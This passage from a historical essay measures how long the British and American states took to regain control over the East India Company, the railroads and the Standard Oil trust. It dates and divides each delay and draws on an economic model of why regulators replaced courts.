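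Hastings's trial failed as a means of controlling the Company. He was one former employee, and convicting him would not have taken any power from the directors. Edward Thurlow, who presided, said that corporations "have neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". Pitt's Act had also created a special court for crimes committed in India, but it seems never to have tried anyone. When Hastings returned to the Commons in 1813 to give evidence for the Company, the members stood out of respect. His trial may still have frightened later governors into behaving better, though that is hard to measure.

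A duller dispute in 1788 is better evidence of who was in charge, because the government overruled the Company on soldiers and money. The Board of Control ordered four of the king's regiments to India and charged the cost to Indian revenues. The directors refused to pay, because an Act of 1781 had made the Company responsible only for troops it had asked for. Pitt had Parliament pass a new Act declaring that the Board had the power it claimed. In return, he accepted a limit on the number of troops the Board could charge to India and agreed that it could not raise salaries without the consent of the directors and Parliament.

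### Charters that ran out

Before Plassey, the government used the end of a charter mainly to raise money. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the Company had lent the state more than £4 million in return for extensions of its privileges. The extension of 1744 ran until 1780, and an Act of 1781 extended the privileges into the 1790s. From 1793 Parliament renewed them for twenty years at a time, and the renewals became reviews of how the Company governed.

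An expiry date on the Company's privileges gave ministers an occasion to set conditions. It also meant that delay hurt the Company, which would lose those privileges if Parliament passed nothing.

| Charter act | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | Very little | Its trade monopoly, territories and appointments |
| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India | The China and tea trades, territories and most appointments |
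| 1833 | The China and tea monopolies and the right to trade at all | Administration of India, in trust for the Crown |
| 1853 | Appointments, a fixed term, and the right to choose all its directors | Administration until Parliament decided otherwise |

A deadline made Parliament review the Company in 1793, but Parliament did not look closely, and the review accomplished little. Britain had just gone to war with France, India's finances looked healthy, and the president of the Board of Control was a close friend of Pitt. The Act promised the Treasury £500,000 a year out of surplus revenue, but the surplus never appeared.

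In 1813 Parliament examined the Company much more closely. A Commons committee had spent four years investigating the Company, whose wars had put it in financial trouble again. British merchants, shut out of European ports by Napoleon, wanted to trade with Asia. The Company replied that it needed its trading profits to pay for governing India. But it had mixed its commercial and territorial accounts so thoroughly that nobody could tell whether most of those profits existed. The new Act required it to keep the two sets of accounts separate.

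The Act of 1813 also settled an old argument about ownership. The Company had long claimed that the Bengal revenue was its private property because it had come as a gift from the Mughal emperor rather than by conquest, which would have given the Crown a stronger claim. The Act declared that the Crown had "undoubted sovereignty" over the territories, forty-six years after Parliament first bargained with the Company over their revenue.

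Twenty years later the Company had to close its commercial business altogether, but its shareholders received a fixed dividend of 10.5%, or £630,000 a year, from Indian taxes. Parliament could end the dividend only by paying them twice the face value of their stock. Over the forty years to 1874 the dividend came to about £25 million.

By 1853 the Company was a private body that administered an empire for the state, and the main argument for keeping it was that ministers would otherwise gain hundreds of well-paid jobs to give to their supporters. That year's charter act, passed seventy years after Fox's bill, weakened the argument. It took appointments away from the directors, and the Board of Control opened the Indian civil service to competitive examination.

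The charter reviews also slowed reform. Each twenty-year charter guaranteed a review when it ended, which gave everyone a reason to put off reform until then. Parliament passed few laws about India between 1833 and 1853 for this reason.

### What slowed Parliament

From the Company's first conquests in India until 1772 or 1773, few politicians would have accepted that making policy for India was part of their job. Bowen explains that Indian affairs had played little part in Westminster politics, so members of Parliament treated the problems of the 1760s as internal matters for the Company to settle.

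India was also far away. A letter by sailing ship took about half a year, so a minister might wait a year for an answer. Parliament passed the Regulating Act in June 1773, but the new councillors and judges did not reach Calcutta until October 1774. In 1776 a discouraged Hastings gave his agents in London conditional permission to offer his resignation. The directors accepted it and began arranging a successor. Meanwhile, the death of one opponent had given Hastings control of the council again, and he announced he was staying. The Supreme Court ruled that his resignation was invalid.

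Dalrymple says that around 40% of members of Parliament owned Company stock, and that more than a fifth of the Company's directors sat in Parliament at some point. He also says that about one member in twenty sat on the Company's board. That can't have been true at any one time, because a twentieth of the 558 members of the Commons is about 28, and the board had only 24 seats.

The Acts of 1773 passed by enormous majorities despite members' shareholdings in the Company. A shareholder in a bankrupt company had good reason to support a government rescue, even one with conditions. Stock ownership probably did more to make Parliament save the Company than to stop Parliament from regulating it.

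The government had much the same interest. It first owed the Company money, then received annual payments from it, and after 1773 the Company owed it money. By the end of the century, Dalrymple writes, the Company spent about £8.5 million a year in Britain, equal to a quarter of government spending. Times Higher Education's *Era of gentlemanly capitalism secured jewel in the crown*, a review of Bowen's book, describes a growing number of people who earned part of their living from the Company, including sailors, shipbuilders and makers of small arms. Closing the Company suddenly would have hurt many people who had never been to India.

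The fear of giving ministers control of Indian patronage was probably the main reason the Company survived after 1784. Poor communications and public debt also mattered, but any British government of India would have faced them. Patronage was a reason to keep a private company between ministers and Indian appointments, and Parliament did not solve that problem until it introduced competitive examinations in the 1850s.

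### Rebellion and the end of Company rule, 1857 to 1874

In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the revolt grew into a war across much of northern India. Dalrymple puts the dead in the hundreds of thousands. In February 1858 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, introduced a bill to transfer the government of India to the Crown. The Company opposed it with a petition written by its employee, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, but the bill easily won its first important vote.

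Palmerston then lost office over an unrelated bill. His successors proposed a council for India partly elected by voters in Manchester and other large towns, but the idea was dropped after Parliament ridiculed it. A third version became the Government of India Act in August 1858, about fifteen months after the mutiny began.

The Act replaced the directors and the Board of Control with a secretary of state, a cabinet minister who worked with a council of fifteen. The Company's army and navy passed to the Crown. Some of its European soldiers objected that Parliament could not transfer them like property and demanded payment for re-enlisting. The government offered them a discharge instead.

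Parliament could act this quickly because most of what it needed already existed. The Board of Control had supervised Indian government for 74 years, and the new department took over its staff and the Company's. The first council included seven members elected by the Company's directors. Parliament did not dissolve the Company until 1874.

The change was much smaller for Indians. The secretary of state answered to a Parliament they could not vote for. Indian taxpayers still had to pay the Company's debts and its shareholders' dividend. An Act of 1833 had declared that no Indian should be barred from office because of religion, birthplace or color, but candidates for the senior civil service had to take an examination in England. From 1861 the governor-general could appoint people from outside the government to a lawmaking council, but its members could not question his administration's actions.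 Dalrymple writes that economic exploitation for Britain's benefit continued much as before. British rule ended in 1947, 190 years after Plassey.

### How long did it take?

The answer ranges from 8 years to 101, depending on the two dates.

| Counting from | First statute, 1773 | Board of Control, 1784 | Government wins dispute over troops, 1788 | Crown takes over, 1858 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of Plassey, 1757 | 16 years | 27 years | 31 years | 101 years |
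| Right to collect revenue, 1765 | 8 years | 19 years | 23 years | 93 years |

Dalrymple does not give the dates behind his count of 85 years, but it matches the interval between the Regulating Act of 1773, the state's first serious attempt to control the Company, and the takeover of 1858, its last step. That interval leaves out the years when the Company had power and Parliament had not yet tried to control it, although he counts a famine and a bankruptcy from before 1773 among the things it took to bring the Company under control. The whole delay was longer than 85 years if it ended in 1858, but much shorter if the government was already in charge before then.

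The best date for effective control is 1788. Pitt's Act of 1784 gave ministers the power to overrule the Company, and in 1788 they used it to win a serious dispute about troops and revenue. The Regulating Act of 1773 is too early, because in 1782 the shareholders could still defy the Commons over the most important job in India. If legal power alone counts as control, the date is 1784.

The directors kept some real power after 1788. They made most appointments until 1853 and could recall a governor-general without the government's consent, as they did in 1844 when they removed Lord Ellenborough against the cabinet's wishes. This is the best evidence that the state regained control later. But Parliament had deliberately left appointments and recall with the directors, and the Board could give them orders on war, revenue and administration. Bowen describes the Company at its end in 1858 as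 an imperial arm of the British state, and Colley notes that it had lost much of its independence before the rebellion.

The wars of conquest are weak evidence that the Company was still independent. Pitt's Act declared that schemes of conquest were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", yet governors-general conquered much of India over the next forty years. Bowen reports that people in London consistently opposed taking more territory, which suggests that the directors had as much trouble restraining their governors as ministers did. The government had gained control over the Company in London, but not reliable control over officials who were half a year away by sea. A Crown government would have faced the same problem.

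Nine of the 31 years from Plassey to 1788 passed before the Commons ordered an inquiry. On Bowen's account, Parliament took longer to recognize the problem, perhaps 15 years, because the early inquiries were about money and few members yet thought it was their duty to govern India. Parliament took seven years to get from the first inquiry to the Regulating Act, then most of the remaining 15 to discover that the Act did not work and agree on a better one. If Parliament had given ministers the power to issue orders in 1773, it might have saved about a decade, though the quarrel over patronage would probably have started sooner.

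## American railroads, 1860s to 1910

Between 1840 and 1890 private railroad companies, helped by federal land grants and local subsidies, connected all but the most thinly settled parts of the United States. Competition among them was uneven. Kanazawa and Noll (1994), in *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation*, explain that grain from a large midwestern city could reach the Atlantic on any of several railroads, or by barge when the waterways were open. Most farming communities, however, had one railroad and no navigable water.

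### A higher charge for a shorter trip

The Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway charged $39 to carry a 26,000-pound carload from Peoria, Illinois, to New York. On the same day it agreed to carry a carload of the same weight and class from Gilman for $65, although Gilman was 86 miles nearer to New York. The figures come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886), which ended Illinois's attempt to punish the railroad.

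The railroad accepted $39 for the longer trip, so that sum presumably covered the trip's direct cost. Neither weight nor distance explains the other $26 on the Gilman bill, which was 40% of the total. Shippers in Gilman probably paid it because they had worse alternatives than shippers in Peoria.

The railroad may have charged Gilman more than Peoria only to cover its costs. Suppose that each town ships 100 carloads, that each carload adds $35 to the railroad's expenses, and that track, stations and debt cost another $3,400. Peoria's shippers will leave if the rate goes above $39 per carload. At that rate they contribute only $400 to the shared costs, so Gilman's shippers must contribute the other $3,000 by paying $65 per carload. If a law required equal rates, the railroad would have to charge both towns $52. Peoria's shippers would then leave, and Gilman's would have to pay $69 to keep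 the line open.

The economist Frank Taussig made the general version of this argument in 1891, and wrote that traffic that keeps coming at high rates "will continue to be taxed high". Recounting the debate, the Cato Institute (2015) concludes that the proper test for monopoly profit compares a railroad's total revenue with its total costs. That is a good answer to the charge of greed, but it doesn't settle who should decide how much Gilman pays toward the track. Shippers in the 1870s could also do little to check whether the shared costs were really $3,400.

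### The states act first

Railroad charters restricted what legislatures could do later, unlike the East India Company's privileges, which expired. In the Dartmouth College case of 1819, the Supreme Court had ruled that a charter was a contract, which a state could not rewrite unless it had reserved the right to do so. Some states therefore amended their constitutions before they tried to regulate railroads.

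Illinois voted to regulate railroads in 1870 and became the first state with a permanent agency to regulate prices. Its citizens voted separately on the railroad article, which let Kanazawa and Noll compare support across counties. Rural voters overwhelmingly supported the article, but support was weaker in counties that had no railroad yet, where a substantial minority apparently feared that regulation would keep one from being built. Regulation seems not to have reduced railroad investment in Illinois.

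Other midwestern states passed similar laws between 1869 and 1875. People called them Granger laws after the Grange, a farmers' organization founded in 1867, but the University of Groningen's *The Granger Laws* reports that city merchants campaigned for them as actively as farmers did. Some of the laws did not last. Wisconsin's highest court upheld the state's Potter Law of 1874, but the railroads then "elected a more sympathetic Legislature", which repealed it in 1876, according to the Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*. Iowa fixed rates by statute in 1874. The railroads recruited friendly candidates while rising crop prices calmed the farmers, according to Iowa History Journal's *Larrabee's battle against the railroads*. In 1878 the legislature replaced fixed rates with a three-member board that could inspect a railroad's books and give advice.

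The Supreme Court upheld the Granger laws in March 1877, after Wisconsin had abandoned its own law. The main case, *Munn v. Illinois*, concerned Chicago grain warehouses, where nine firms together set the price of storage for much of the Midwest's harvest. Chief Justice Morrison Waite held that owners who put their property to a use "affected with a public interest" must accept public control of it, including limits on prices. He wrote that common carriers "exercise a sort of public office", and that voters could remove legislators who abused the power to regulate. Justice Stephen Field dissented, arguing that the same reasoning would let a legislature fix the rent of every house.

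Field lost the case, but over the next twenty years the Court adopted much of his argument. *Supreme Court Case*, the University of Groningen's annotated text of the decision, traces the Court's retreat from it. In 1890 the Court ruled that a state could not make its commission's rates final, because judges had to be able to review whether the rates were reasonable. In 1898 it added that rates had to give the company a fair return on the value of its property.

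### Thirteen years of votes in Congress

Complaints about railroads had been a public issue since at least the mid-1850s, but Congress held no recorded vote on railroad prices until 1874. Poole and Rosenthal (1994), in *Congress and Railroad Regulation*, attribute the delay partly to a belief that federal regulation of state-chartered companies would violate states' rights. Congress had not acted even when railroads hindered the Union in the Civil War. The Baltimore and Ohio refused to connect with other lines in Baltimore, so in April 1861 troops going to defend Washington had to march through a hostile crowd, and four of them died.

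In the nearly twenty years to 1887, members of Congress introduced more than 150 bills to regulate railroads, according to Gordon's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The first to pass the House, by 121 votes to 115 in 1874, would have created a federal board with power to set maximum rates. Almost all of its support came from Republicans, but the Republican Senate never took it up.

Democrats then took over the cause. A Pittsburgh congressman introduced a bill on behalf of independent oil refiners under pressure from Standard Oil, and John Reagan of Texas reworked it. Reagan had doubted that Congress had the power to regulate railroads until he read the *Munn* decision. His bill prohibited abuses directly and let shippers sue. Shelby Cullom, an Illinois Republican, led the Senate toward a commission with wide discretion, which railroads were likely to find easier to accept.

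The bill nearly failed in December 1884 over race. James O'Hara, a Black Republican from North Carolina, proposed that it also ban racial discrimination against passengers, and the House agreed. O'Hara may well have been sincere, but opponents of regulation saw that his amendment could turn white southerners against the bill. Reagan's side saved the bill with an amendment for "separate but equal" facilities, which passed by 132 to 124. The Senate later removed those words.

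Poole and Rosenthal wanted to know whether members voted according to their districts' economic interests or their general politics. They used every vote in each member's career to estimate that member's position on a two-dimensional map. One dimension roughly separated the parties, and the other separated city from country. They then tried to predict the railroad votes, either from the map or from economic facts such as the value of farmland and the return on railroad investment.

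In 1878 the map was almost useless, because both parties split over Reagan's bill with no clear pattern. By the mid-1880s two stable coalitions had formed. On the three closest House votes of 1886 and 1887, the map classified about nine members in ten correctly, while the economic facts classified 73% to 81% correctly. Southern and border-state Democrats were the core of support for strict regulation, joined by some Republicans from farming states, and the opposition came mainly from New England and the large eastern cities. Regulation had become part of a wider conflict between the poor South and northern capital. The votes don't show which constituents or lobbyists persuaded whom, but they make it hard to credit farmers alone, or any other single interest.

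On October 25, 1886, the Supreme Court ruled for the railroad in the Wabash case, holding that Illinois could not regulate any part of a trip to another state, even the miles inside Illinois. The ruling left the most important traffic with no regulator, and some scholars believe the House and Senate would otherwise have stayed deadlocked. Poole and Rosenthal disagree. The Senate had passed Cullom's bill by 47 to 4 in May, and the House had passed Reagan's by 192 to 41 in July, so both chambers already wanted a law and were arguing about its form. The decision may have hurried the compromise, but Congress never voted on the same two options both before and after it, so the votes cannot settle the question.

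In the compromise, Cullom got his commission and Reagan got a ban on pooling, in which competing railroads shared out their traffic or revenue. The House approved the Interstate Commerce Act by 219 to 41, and President Cleveland signed it on February 4, 1887.

### A commission that could not set a rate

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" charges and banned secret discounts to favored customers. It made railroads publish their rates and give ten days' notice of an increase. A commission of five could summon witnesses and demand company records. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* notes that some provisions encouraged competition while others penalized it. For example, the ban on pooling pushed railroads to compete for traffic, but the ban on discounts removed one of their preferred ways to do so.

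The Act also prohibited charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line, but only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". In the Alabama Midland case of 1897, the Supreme Court accepted that competition at the farther town could make the circumstances different. On that reading, the railroad could have defended its Gilman rate by citing competition at Peoria, which was the situation that had led to the complaints.

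The commission lost most of its power over rates the same year, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it could not set them. In May 1894 the commission had ordered a group of railroads to charge no more than listed maximum rates on freight from Cincinnati and Chicago to eight southern cities. The railroads ignored the order, and the commission sued. Justice David Brewer wrote for the Court that judging a past rate was a judicial act but prescribing a future one was a legislative act, and that Congress had never clearly given the commission so large a power as prescribing rates. He quoted a series of state laws to show that legislatures granted this power explicitly when they meant to. The commission could still condemn a 25-cent rate, but the railroad could replace it with one of 24 cents and wait for the next complaint.

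Railroads did not have to obey the Interstate Commerce Commission's orders until a court enforced them, so they appealed almost every one. Courts heard the evidence from the start, and the companies learned to save their best evidence for court, which made the commission look careless. The railroads won 15 of 16 rate cases in the Supreme Court, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. The Cato Institute cites a count of 32 railroad wins in 35 federal cases, which the economist Hugo Meyer used in 1905 to argue that the commission, not the courts, had misread the law. After the defeats of 1897, the commissioners told the public that they were "powerless" to protect it.

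### What Congress added from 1903 to 1910

The Elkins Act of 1903 made it an offense to depart from a published rate, and punished customers who took rebates as well as railroads that gave them. Many railroads welcomed it, because large shippers had been forcing them to give rebates. The act did nothing about published rates that were too high.

In February 1905 the House passed a bill on railroad rates by 326 to 17, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Theodore Roosevelt kept pressing for such a law, but none was enacted until sixteen months later, when he signed the Hepburn Act in June 1906. After a complaint and a hearing, the Interstate Commerce Commission could now replace an unreasonable rate with a maximum of its own. Its rulings now had the force of law, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Hepburn Act*. The Act also prescribed standard bookkeeping, so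 officials could compare railroads' costs.

Judges might still have undone all of this, since the Act set no standard for a reasonable rate. Gordon (1986), in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Illinois Central Railroad 215 U.S. 452 (1910)*, dates their change of attitude to two Supreme Court decisions. In 1907 the Court stopped re-examining the commission's findings of fact. In January 1910 it said it would review whether the commission had the power to make an order, but would not overturn an order merely because it seemed unwise.

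The Mann-Elkins Act of June 1910 closed two remaining gaps. It let the commission suspend a proposed rate increase while it investigated, and required the railroad to prove that the new rate was reasonable. It also deleted the "substantially similar circumstances" wording that had ruined the short-haul rule. In February 1911 the commission used its new power to refuse general increases that railroads in the East and West badly wanted.

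### Forty-five years

The end of the Civil War in 1865 is a workable starting date for the railroads as a whole, because many states began trying harder to regulate rates soon afterward. The first federal statute came in 1887, 22 years after the war ended. Illinois had a statute within six years, by 1871, but the Wabash decision held that state laws like it could not cover interstate traffic.

Effective control is best dated to 1910, which makes that delay 45 years. By then the commission could set rates and stop increases, the courts were enforcing its orders, and within months it won a major dispute. If legal power over rates is enough, the date could be 1906 and the delay 41 years. Counting from the first public complaints in the mid-1850s would add about a decade to either figure.

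| Period | Main obstacle | Part of the delay | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1865–1874 | Congress did not yet treat railroad rates as its business | Recognition | 9 |
| 1874–1887 | House and Senate could not agree on a bill | Decision | 13 |
| 1887–1897 | Railroads fought the commission's orders in court | Contest | 10 |
| 1897–1906 | The commission had no power to set rates | Capacity | 9 |
| 1906–1910 | Courts and Congress had yet to settle how far the new power went | Contest | 4 |

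The nine years after 1897 are the hardest to classify. Congress could have supplied the missing power at any time, and railroad influence in the Senate was one reason it did not. A historian could therefore fairly count those years as part of the contest delay, which would then last 23 years. The courts were also not the only obstacle before 1897, because the commission was lenient with the railroads in its first few years and approved many exceptions to the short-haul rule. Either way, more than half of the 45 years came after Congress had passed its law.

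### Did the railroads want to be regulated?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965) that the railroads themselves were the most important advocates of federal regulation. Competition kept driving rates down, and private agreements to hold them up kept failing. A federal commission could steady prices and protect the companies from hostile state legislatures. If Kolko was right, the railroads captured the law, using a power meant to restrain them for their own benefit.

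Some of the evidence fits the view that the railroads wanted regulation. They got a commission instead of the direct enforcement in court that Reagan had proposed, and they benefited from the Elkins Act. Kanazawa and Noll report that research on the commission found that towns with one railroad got some relief, while the large railroads found it easier to keep prices up between major cities. In a passage of Kolko's book reproduced by neilseconomics (2019), a railroad leader named Harrison says of the end of laissez-faire, "Personally, I do not repine at the change." But the railroads could have come to accept a regulator without having asked for one.

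The railroads' conduct is the main problem for Kolko's account. They wanted legal pools, but the Act of 1887 banned pooling. They defied the order of 1894 and spent years appealing others, which they would have had little reason to do if they controlled the commission. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Railroad Regulation*, they opposed rate regulation under Roosevelt "with all their power". The votes in Congress also split between a coalition that favored the railroads, which tried to weaken the bill, and one that did not. MasterResource, a free-market blog, quotes the historian Maury Klein as saying that other scholars have "pretty thoroughly demolished" Kolko's version of capture.

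The evidence does support a milder version of Kolko's claim, that the railroads could not prevent a federal law, so they worked to get one they could accept, and succeeded for about a decade. The 1887 law still counts as a step toward regaining control, because most of those who voted for it meant to restrain the railroads and because Congress later used the commission it created to establish real control. If Congress had done nothing more after 1887, Kolko's description would have been close to the truth. But the commission's refusals to allow higher rates in 1911 are much harder to explain as capture, since the railroads wanted higher rates from it more than anything else.

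## The industrial trusts, 1879 to 1914

In the 1870s John D. Rockefeller and his partners bought or took stakes in most of the oil refineries in the United States. State laws generally did not let one corporation own shares in another, so the partners needed another way to run the refineries as a single business. They transferred their holdings to three trustees under the first trust agreement, which *The Growth and Reorganization of Refining Capacity around the Formation Period* (Kotani, 1998) dates to April 1879. The agreement called for the trustees to divide the property among Standard Oil's 37 stockholders, but according to the 1909 court opinion in *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (vLex), they kept it together and used the earnings to buy more. By 1882 they held property worth more than $55 million.

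A second agreement, in January 1882, put the stock of forty companies under nine trustees, mostly Rockefeller and his associates. A Pittsburgh refiner who had exchanged shares for trust certificates had no reason to undercut a Cleveland refinery, because the trust pooled the profits of both. The trustees could close plants and set prices throughout the combination, although each company still looked independent to outsiders.

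*The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966) estimates that Standard controlled 90% to 95% of American refining capacity in 1880. Standard also had a near-monopoly of the pipelines and tanks that collected crude oil. This gave it something like a power to tax oil producers, since a well owner with no other pipeline was in much the same position as a farmer with only one railroad. But the trust had no army or courts of its own, and it depended on the public courts because its certificates had value only as long as judges would enforce the trust agreement.

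### The Sherman Act

Rockefeller kept the agreement secret until 1888, when the New York Senate and Congress both investigated trusts and its text became public. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, then sued to have it declared void. The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust* recounts that Marcus Hanna, who later ran William McKinley's presidential campaign, was among those who pressed Watson to drop the case. Watson refused, and he won in March 1892.

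The victory achieved little. The trust had controlled 84 companies. According to the federal government's later account, which the U.S. Supreme Court summarized, the trustees moved their stock in 64 of these companies to the other 20 and kept control of those 20. Ohio went back to court in 1897. By 1899 New Jersey allowed one corporation to own others, and that year the owners put the whole combination under the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey and raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million.

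Congress had meanwhile passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in July 1890, almost unanimously. It outlawed every combination "in restraint of trade" among the states and made it a crime to monopolize any part of that trade. Senator John Sherman told his colleagues, "we should not submit to an autocrat of trade". The maximum penalty was a $5,000 fine and a year in prison, but the government could also ask a court to break up a combination.

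For more than a decade, the government hardly used the Sherman Act against industrial companies. In *United States v. E. C. Knight Company* (1895), the Supreme Court let the American Sugar Refining Company keep four Philadelphia refineries whose purchase had given it control of nearly all the country's sugar refining. The Court reasoned that refining was manufacturing, which only the states could regulate, and not interstate commerce.

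Judges were more willing to apply the Act to workers. In 1894 a federal court in Chicago relied on the Act to jail Eugene Debs, the leader of a national railroad strike, although the Supreme Court upheld his sentence on other grounds. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a hatters' union had violated the Act by organizing a boycott, and the ruling exposed the union's members to triple damages.

The Sherman Act still had some force against business. In 1899 the Supreme Court used it against pipe manufacturers who had fixed prices. Competitors now had reason to fear agreeing on prices but little reason to fear merging, which probably encouraged some to merge. The years from 1895 to 1904 brought the largest wave of consolidation in American history, and President McKinley did not use the Act against any of the mergers, according to *Politics and Antitrust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate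 Governance, 2019).

### A new president and an old law

An anarchist shot McKinley in September 1901, and Theodore Roosevelt, who was known to want restraints on large combinations, became president. Baker, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy*, used the assassination as a natural experiment. They found that, relative to what the wider market would predict, the shares of firms that had taken part in mergers lost more than others, both then and when Roosevelt brought his first antitrust suit. Share prices show only what investors expected, but these losses suggest that investors did not think the Knight decision had left the Sherman Act powerless.

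That first suit, in 1902, was against the Northern Securities Company, through which J. P. Morgan and others had combined competing railroads in the Northwest. In 1904 the Supreme Court ordered the company dissolved by five votes to four. Railroads were plainly interstate commerce, so the government did not have to argue about manufacturing. But Northern Securities, like Standard Oil of New Jersey, was a holding company, a corporation that exists to own shares in others.

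Roosevelt sued under the same ban on monopoly that McKinley had done little to enforce. Congress then helped in 1903 by creating the Bureau of Corporations to investigate large companies and passing a law to speed up important antitrust cases. The Bureau's investigations of oil and tobacco became a basis for the government's suits against the largest firms in both industries.

### Four and a half years in court

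The government sued Standard Oil on November 15, 1906, naming 71 companies and partnerships and seven men. The court took seven months to deal with the defendants' objections, including a challenge to its jurisdiction, and appoint an examiner to collect evidence. The examiner needed another 21 months. Four judges heard the case in April 1909 and ruled for the government that November. The appeal took 18 months, partly because the Supreme Court heard the arguments twice. On May 15, 1911, the justices upheld the order to dissolve the company. Standard had about six months to comply, so the break-up came five years after the government filed suit.

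The case took this long even on the fast track created by the 1903 law. Standard had good reason to prolong it, but resistance does not account for all of the time. The evidence ran to about twelve thousand pages and covered nearly forty years of business, and Chief Justice Edward White called it "a jungle of conflicting testimony". Even without resistance, the government would have needed much of that time to treat the defendants fairly.

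The oil market changed while the courts were deciding what to do about the monopoly Rockefeller had built on lamp oil. In 1904 lamp oil made up 62% of the value of American refineries' main products, and gasoline less than 15%. By 1914 gasoline's share had risen to 34% and lamp oil's had fallen to 27%.

### How much had competition already done?

Standard's share of refining capacity fell from 90–95% in 1880 to 82% in 1899, 70% in 1906 and 64% in 1911. Most of the decline came before the federal suit. Kotani reports that independent refiners' share of capacity also rose in the trust's first years, from 9% in 1881 to 23% in 1884, though Standard later regained some of this.

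Williamson and colleagues give three main reasons why new rivals entered the oil industry. Drillers kept finding oil in new places, where a newcomer could start with little capital. Crude from some of the new fields was better suited to products such as fuel oil than to kerosene, which Standard mainly wanted to make. Standard was also slow to respond. In 1911 it still sold about three-quarters of the country's kerosene, but less than a third of the country's fuel oil.

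The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* also credits new oil and new competitors, and adds that the break-up tripled Rockefeller's wealth. The break-up therefore failed to punish him financially, but that is little evidence about whether the state regained control. A better objection is that the old company's stockholders received shares in all of the new ones, so for some time the successors had much the same owners and little reason to compete with each other.

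The state still deserves some credit for Standard's lost market share, and much of that credit belongs to Texas. Texas had brought an antitrust case against Standard's main sales affiliate there, which is one reason historians give for Standard's decision to stay out of the Gulf Coast oil fields except as a buyer. Gulf Oil and the Texas Company, later Texaco, grew up there instead. Nobody can say how large Standard's share would have been without that lawsuit. The 1911 decision came too late to explain any of the decline, although fear of it may have made Standard more cautious. The decision did establish that the federal government could break up the country's best-known industrial company against its owners' will.

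### The laws of 1914

The Supreme Court ruled against Standard Oil but also decided that the Sherman Act banned only "unreasonable" restraints of trade. Companies and their critics then had to wait for a judge to decide which restraints were unreasonable. Congress responded with two laws in 1914. The Federal Trade Commission Act, passed in September, prohibited "unfair methods of competition" and created a commission that could investigate companies and order them to stop. The Clayton Act, passed in October, prohibited particular practices, such as charging some customers more than others in order to hurt competitors, and exempted some activities of unions and farmers' organizations from antitrust law.

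Neither law made it illegal for a company to be large. *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019) explains that policy makers wanted to protect the country from the dangers of very large firms without punishing firms that had grown by innovating. The courts made the same distinction. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up U.S. Steel, although it was then far larger than any competitor.

### Thirty-two years

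| Counting from | Sherman Act, 1890 | Northern Securities decision, 1904 | Standard Oil decision, 1911 | Clayton and FTC acts, 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trust agreement, 1879 | 11 years | 25 years | 32 years | 35 years |
| Agreement made public, 1888 | 2 years | 16 years | 23 years | 26 years |

The best date for effective control is 1911, when the government ordered Standard Oil, the most powerful trust, to break up, and it complied. Someone who thinks control requires a permanent agency would choose 1914. Either date makes the state look slightly more powerful than it was, because Standard Oil was weaker by then than in 1880.

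Recognition took about nine of the 32 years, until the investigations of 1888, and deciding to pass a law took only two more. The remaining 21 years are harder to divide. The government lacked investigators until 1903, and the lawsuit and its aftermath took up the last five years. But for much of the 1890s, the main obstacle was that the officials in charge of enforcing the Act had little desire to do so. This counts as contest delay if political resistance includes an administration friendly to the companies.

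### Why courts were not enough

*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) offers an economic explanation of why Americans turned from lawsuits to regulators in these years. In this account, a company facing a penalty can pay it or *subvert* the law, by bribing or threatening officials or by using expensive lawyers to delay a case for years. The company chooses whichever is cheaper.

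Suppose a refinery can prevent fires by spending $10,000 a year on equipment, and has a 10% chance of a fire each year without it. If the company pays a penalty only after a fire, the penalty has to be more than $100,000 to make the equipment worth buying, because the company expects to pay it one year in ten. An inspector with a 50% chance of noticing the missing equipment each year can get the same result with a fine of just over $20,000.

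A rare, large penalty gives a company more reason to corrupt the process than a frequent, small one. Suppose subverting either the court or the inspector costs $50,000. The company would spend that to escape a $100,000 court penalty, at an average of $5,000 a year. This is half the price of the equipment, so the company goes without it. But if the inspector's fine is $25,000, paying it costs less than subverting the inspector. Going without the equipment then costs an average of $12,500 a year, so the company buys it.

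The last factor is size. A large refinery needs more equipment than a small one, so it takes larger penalties to make it comply, but Glaeser and Shleifer assume that subverting a judge or an inspector costs it no more.

| Yearly cost of prevention | Court penalty needed | Inspector's fine needed | What works if subversion costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $25,000 | $5,000 | Either |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | Inspector only |
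| $30,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 | Neither |

On this account, courts were good enough for America in 1832, when an incomplete federal survey found only 106 manufacturing firms with assets above $100,000. By 1917, there were 278 firms with assets above $20 million. In the model, the government has two remedies for the company in the bottom row. It can make officials harder to corrupt, for example by appointing them on merit, or it can break up the company. Splitting it into three equal companies would put each in the middle row, where an inspector is enough.

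These results hold if the company pays for subversion only after it gets caught, as in the example. In Glaeser and Shleifer's formal version, however, the company pays in advance. It would then compare $50,000 with the cost of prevention, so smaller fines would lose their advantage.

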